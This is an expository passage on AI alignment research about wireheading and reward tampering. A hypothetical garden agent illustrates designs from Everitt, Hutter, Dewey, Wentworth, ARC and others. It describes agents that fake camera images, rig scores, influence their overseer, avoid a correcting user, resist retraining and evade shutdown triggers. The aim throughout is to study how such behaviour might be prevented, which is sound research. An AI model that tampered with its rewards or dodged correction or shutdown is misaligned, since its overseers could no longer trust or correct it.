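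The weak point is $u_q$, which the designers have to write before they know what the agent's world model will look like. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as a description or some images, to match to a structure in its world model once that model exists. This assumes that an algorithm for the matching exists. Photographs of healthy tomatoes might match the variable for what is on the screen better than the variable for the plants.

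Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a goal about states protects against faking only if it ignores the part of the state where the faking happens. Their example is a utility function that returns whatever the reward sensor reports. Because the sensor is part of the world, this is a goal about the state of the world, and so is "a working screen displays green leaves". Hibbard's design therefore excludes a sensory goal but still allows a substrate goal.

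Everitt and colleagues' *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input. For example, an agent might store its beliefs as two numbers, the first for "healthy" and the second for "wilted". If further training swaps their positions, a reward function that still uses the first number will favour wilted plants. One remedy is for the agent to keep judging its plans with its current world model. The beliefs must also include the relevant facts, and a model trained only to predict pictures may leave out root rot.

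### Learning what to value

If the designers can't write the goal down, the agent might learn it. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions $U$ and a rule for how probable each one is after any given history. The agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

where $h$ runs over complete future histories. The agent weighs each utility function by the probability it would assign at the end, after seeing everything in $h$.

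*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to bring you a sandwich and doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. The drone would see no benefit in finding out where you are if it judged by its present, undecided goal, but finding out would be well worth a little effort if it judged by the goal it will have once it knows. A garden agent that was unsure whether its designers wanted healthy plants or attractive pictures would have a similar reason to ask them. It would gain nothing from a recording unless its rule treated green pictures as evidence that the designers wanted pictures.

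The outcome therefore depends on the rule, which the designers must supply. If the rule relies on what the gardener says, the agent may gain by influencing the gardener. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests imagining that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains, and asking whether it would expect to benefit from pressing it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, identified when certain kinds of agents have a motive to steer the choice of their own values, and designed an "indifferent" agent without that motive. Another remedy is for the agent to predict changes to its goal using a model in which its actions can't affect those changes.

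Dewey's formula also requires the agent to consider every possible future. A real agent would have to approximate this, perhaps by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. It would then have a reason to sabotage its later self, because that self will care about a period that extends further into the future.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that an AI could infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behaviour, because people want many things as a means to something more basic. For example, a gardener might want the hose mended, the frost kept out and the camera lens cleaned. A wish for healthy plants would explain all three, whereas a wish for good pictures would explain only the clean lens. This inference would help an agent work out what the gardener wants, but the agent would act on it only if it already had the goal of doing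 what she wants.

### Judging plans by the present goal

An agent that plans for the highest score can cheat by changing the scoring program or the picture the program receives. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to look for motives to do this, drawing an arrow wherever one thing can affect another. An agent can have an instrumental goal to change something only if a path of arrows runs from its actions, through that thing, to whatever it maximises. In the garden, one path runs from the valve through the plants and the picture to the score. Another runs from the agent's actions through the scoring program to the score, and the designers would like to remove it. The diagrams can show only that a motive is absent, because an arrow represents a possible effect.

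To cut the path through the program, the agent judges predicted outcomes with the program as it is today. Let $\Theta_t$ be the program's settings at time $t$, and let $k$ be the present. The agent replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

It then gains nothing by rewriting the program tomorrow, because today's version does the judging.

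The designers may still want to correct the program, so the agent shouldn't defend the current version either. Everitt and colleagues compare designs in a grid world where the program wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects it to reward diamonds. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings so that both count, and collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its current program and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always pursue its current goal has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected on the way and collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

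A garden agent of this last kind would let the gardener repair its scoring program. But it could still play a recording, because its current program would give full marks to a fake picture in the future. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining this design with a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs. They show that the combination removes both motives under certain assumptions, including that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

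The analysis leaves open how to write a good reward function. It also covers only agents that maximise what their designers programmed, whereas training might have given the garden agent some other goal.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to learning. Before learning from an experience, the agent uses its current estimate of value to compare the policies it would have with and without learning from it. It rejects the experience if learning from it would produce a worse policy. This reduced reward hacking (getting reward in ways the designers didn't intend) in several grid worlds and in modified versions of three simulated control tasks.

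The method is useful only if the agent comes to value plants before it comes to value pictures. A garden agent that already valued plants would refuse to learn from the first recording that earned a perfect score, but one that already valued pictures would protect that goal just as well and might refuse to learn from the gardener's corrections.

### Treating the score as evidence

Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that treats the score as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to maximise that function instead of the score. They prove that, without a further restriction, this agent does exactly what a reward maximiser would do, because it can arrange for the evidence to favour whichever utility function is easiest to satisfy.

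They illustrate this with chess, but the same numbers work for a garden. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the designers want to keep some old tomato plants, in which case removing them is worth −1. There is a 1/3 chance that they want the bed cleared, in which case removing the plants is worth +1. Leaving the plants alone is worth 0 either way. The expected value of removing them is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

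so the agent should leave them. But suppose it removes the plants and also rigs the score to read 1. Only the hypothesis that the designers wanted the bed cleared predicts a 1, so the agent will become certain of that hypothesis. It can foresee this, and gives the plan a value of 1.

Everitt and Hutter block such plans by restricting the agent to actions that lead only to states $s$ where, for every score $r$,

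$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

$B$ is the agent's prediction of the score it will receive, and $C$ is its prediction of that score based on what the designers might want. After the rigging, a score of 1 has probability 1 under $B$ but only 1/3 under $C$, so the agent isn't allowed to rig the score. The restriction is a version of Armstrong's principle that an agent shouldn't expect its own actions to shift its beliefs about the right values in any particular direction. The agent can still learn from honest scores. In a toy experiment with 20 states, a reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged score, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with honest scores.

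The proofs cover a single action followed by a single score. The list of possible utility functions also matters, because a function that values only a sensor reading of 1 fits every score, honest or rigged, much like the near hypothesis in Cohen and colleagues' box example. Everitt and Hutter suggest that this function might start with too little probability to matter, or that designers could admit only functions that ignore the sensor. The second option would require designers to know which parts of the agent's world model represent the sensor.

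### Whose variable is the plant?

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* treats this kind of difficulty as the main conceptual barrier to alignment. People's values depend on latent variables in their own world models. The gardener wants the plants to be healthy, not just to believe that they are, so she cares about root rot that she will never discover. But "healthy plant" is a variable in her model, and someone has to specify what it corresponds to in the agent's model or in the world. Some variables correspond to nothing, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. An agent that uses the gardener's model inherits her mistakes, but her goal may not be defined in the agent's own model.

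Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI infers that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Similarly, if the gardener ranked photographs of possible gardens, she might teach the agent to prefer diseases that don't show in the leaves.

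Abram Demski, who had written about the problem earlier, replied that designers shouldn't impose a general method for matching one model to another. He argued that people often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and that how they should respond depends on what they want, so an AI should learn which responses they would endorse. That seems right for things that don't exist, such as ghosts. But the gardener's tomatoes do exist, and her agent has to work out which of its thousands of unlabelled variables represent them.

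### Gliders and the reasons for a pattern

In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) works through a small case of finding such a variable automatically. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps.

Imagine scientists who don't know the rules and can't see the grid. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires when its cell is alive. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, the pattern "A fires, then B fires 100 steps later" would occur on 0.0001% of steps, but it occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it consists of.

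They then train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose the model internally fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and reports the states of the two cells. The model contains gliders, but no part of it is labeled "glider".

ARC proposes searching for the reason the model produces so many of these A–B patterns. A rough argument that treats every cell as independent predicts no connection between the sensors. A better argument adds a sequence of events in which the five cells of a glider appear by chance, nothing gets in the glider's way, and it crosses A and then B. This predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is still too low but 40 times the rate for independent sensors.

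We can tell whether a new A–B pattern came from a glider by checking whether the events in the argument happened in that run. If the five cells appeared and their path was clear, the pattern came from a glider. A program could check this without anyone understanding the argument, which would be important for a model with trillions of parameters.

A complete explanation of the connection between the sensors would include several causes. Gliders might account for 99.99% of the connection, and acorns (another small pattern, which expands) for the other 0.01%. To test a new case, the scientists could search for an explanation that covers at least 99.9% of the connection in the training data but doesn't cover the new case. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers 99.99%, so the test flags any pattern that an acorn caused. It would also flag a machine built to fool the sensors.

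However, it would also flag some real gliders. A glider gun is a pattern that emits a series of gliders, and these don't fit an argument that starts with five cells appearing by chance. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two firings. The glider's origin then doesn't matter, as long as a single object set off A and then B. ARC isn't sure this will work. Another difficulty is that one can split any explanation into cases using a feature that is irrelevant, rare in training and present in the new example. Dropping the half with that feature leaves an explanation that still covers nearly all the training data but not the new example, so every new example would look suspicious.

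If the approach does work, ARC expects it to distinguish a strawberry from a perfect imitation. The colour, shape and flavour of a real strawberry go together for the usual reasons, while those of the imitation go together because someone copied them. Even an atom-for-atom replica wouldn't count, though a strawberry that a robot had picked in a field would. In the garden, the plants are the reason that leaves droop as the soil dries and recover after watering, whereas in a recording the reason is a file on a disk. An agent that accepted only the usual reason would therefore not value a recording, however good it looked.

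But looking for the latest common cause could fail for an agent with a single screen. Two patches of one picture both depend on the plant, but also on the frame in the computer's memory, which comes later in the image chain. The method might therefore pick the frame, in which case a recording would pass the test. If the agent had a camera and a soil probe on separate circuits, the latest common cause of their readings would be in the garden.

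### Looking for more of the same

*Half-baked idea*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by a user called Q Home, describes an AI that watches a room full of animals through a camera. Its designers want it to care about the animals, not their images. They could tell it to find a world model containing objects that behave like the shapes in the video, which have certain sizes and move continuously at certain relative speeds. The AI might find the animals, but it might instead find the moving pixels on the camera's screen.

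Q Home suggests looking for the world model that contains the most such objects. Many things in the world move like animals but never appear on camera, so a model limited to the screen would contain fewer of them and wouldn't be chosen. A garden agent might find twelve tomato plants on its screen and thousands more in the surrounding gardens and fields. The search needs some limit on complexity, because a complicated enough model could contain any number of objects, but Q Home doesn't specify what the limit should be.

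A philosophical argument for the proposal is that people mostly care about things they can handle in ordinary ways, so those things should behave fairly simply. Q Home describes a video game in which everything, including the boxes the player pushes around, consists of small balls. An AI should be able to work out that the player cares about the boxes, because they are much easier to control than single balls or particles of light.

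One commenter objected that this leaves too much work to whoever specifies the properties, and that the AI might find those properties in atoms, quantum fields or individual cells. Q Home replied that the aim was only to have the AI care about natural causes of its sense data, and that things people can easily handle should have a simple definition. That definition might not exclude a screen, which people also handle every day.

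Q Home argues that there are always more real things than images because sense data are part of reality too. If that means images count as instances of what they show, an agent that wanted more healthy plants could make them on screens. Everitt and Hutter suggest applying one small test to every part of the agent's model of the world and adding up the results. This has a similar weakness because, although one tampered sensor would hardly change the total, a million screens might change it a lot.

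### Training with channels that disagree

Designers can also change the agent's training without changing its design. The table shows which goals would fit the scores of an agent trained on ordinary episodes and then on one of these additions.

| Addition to training | Goals it counts against | Goals that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| More sensors, all working | None | All the earlier ones, plus "every sensor gives a good reading" |
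| The screen freezes on green, the plants die, and the gardener gives a 0 | A good picture; a working screen showing leaves | Healthy plants; healthy plants with a good picture; the gardener's belief; the recorded score |
| The screen goes dark, the plants thrive, and the gardener gives a 1 | A good picture; a working screen showing leaves; healthy plants with a good picture | Healthy plants; the gardener's belief; the recorded score |
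| Plastic plants fool the gardener, and a weighed harvest later corrects the score to 0 | The gardener's belief at the time; a good picture; a working screen showing leaves | Healthy plants; a heavy reading on the scales; the recorded score |

Extra sensors help only when they disagree and someone finds out what happened, for the same reason that 10,000 faithful episodes left the odds unchanged. The third row is easy to overlook, but after frozen screens alone, the agent could still want both living plants and a good picture, which would give it a reason to protect the screen. A trained network may also need many such episodes, as the agents looking for cheese did.

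The agent must also have some way to tell these episodes apart. If it sees the same green picture whether or not the screen is frozen, it can't respond differently, whatever score it gets. But it can switch on its lamp and see whether the picture brightens. Once it loses points for frozen screens, training would reward checks like this one.

No row of the table rules out the recorded score as the agent's goal, because the recorded score always agrees with itself. More labels couldn't rule it out either, but designers can change how the scores strengthen the agent's behaviour. Uesato and colleagues do this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* by collecting feedback on one action while the agent carries out another. The agent independently draws both actions from the same policy. A supervisor grades the first, and the algorithm learns only from that grade.

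Suppose the gardener gives watering a grade of 1 and tampering with her grading tablet a grade of −1, and that tampering adds 10 to whatever grade the tablet sends next. With ordinary feedback, tampering earns $-1 + 10 = 9$ and watering earns 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With separate feedback, if the agent tampers with probability $p$, the average grades are

$$\text{watering: } 1 + 10p \qquad\qquad \text{tampering: } -1 + 10p$$

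Tampering adds the same number of points to whichever action the gardener is grading, so watering always leads by 2. This works even if she doesn't notice the tampering. Agents trained this way mostly left the movable blocks alone in REALab.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every grade. It fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, such as changing the tablet so that it raises only the grades for changing it. The gardener must also judge the long-term effects of actions that the agent never takes, which is harder than grading what she sees. Training took around 100 million steps, graded by a program, and she couldn't grade that many herself.

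Separate feedback stops training from rewarding the agent for corrupting its own grades, but doesn't determine what the agent wants. Uesato and colleagues note that an agent might still have an incentive to tamper in situations its training didn't cover.

### Stopping when the goal no longer fits

As a fallback, designers could have the agent stop when its goal no longer refers to anything suitable. Gillen thought doing nothing would be a good default for an AI whose values bind to nothing, and proposed a related safeguard in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025). A powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong objective often finds an extreme or strange solution. Gillen compares this to overfitting, in which a learner fits an odd rule to its training data that fails elsewhere, and argues that methods for handling overfitting could help.

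One standard method is to test a rule on data held back from training. The garden's designers could install a soil probe that plays no part in the agent's goal or its training scores. The agent would shut down if it found itself preferring a plan that its world model predicted would produce excellent pictures but a terrible probe reading, such as playing a recording while the plants dried out.

A more general trigger that responded to any radical change in the agent's world model might stop the agent at every real discovery. Suppose the agent makes 200 harmless discoveries for each one that leaves its goal with nothing to refer to, and the trigger wrongly responds to 5% of the harmless ones. There will then be about ten false alarms for each justified stop. That might be tolerable in a garden, where someone can restart the agent in a minute, but not for an AI doing research. Even in a garden,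 after that many false alarms, the gardener may well start restarting the agent without checking why it stopped.

With a narrower trigger, the agent would stop and ask only when its possible goals call for different actions. When it learns about its screen, it could list the plants, the picture and the working screen as things its goal might have been about. On most days all three are reasons to open the valve, so it can carry on. It would stop and ask if it considered playing a recording, because that wouldn't serve all three. Discovering the camera wouldn't shut the agent down, but the agent would have to list the right candidates, and finding the plants in its world model is the problem that Wentworth and ARC were trying to solve.

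The agent also shouldn't try to avoid the trigger. If it counts a shutdown as a loss, it may have a reason not to investigate its own equipment. Everitt and colleagues' technique, in which the agent plans as though it will always follow its present goal, could help, since it comes from earlier work on agents that people can safely interrupt. An agent that plans as though it will never be shut down has no reason to avoid a shutdown, and it also won't prepare for one, for instance by closing the valve first.
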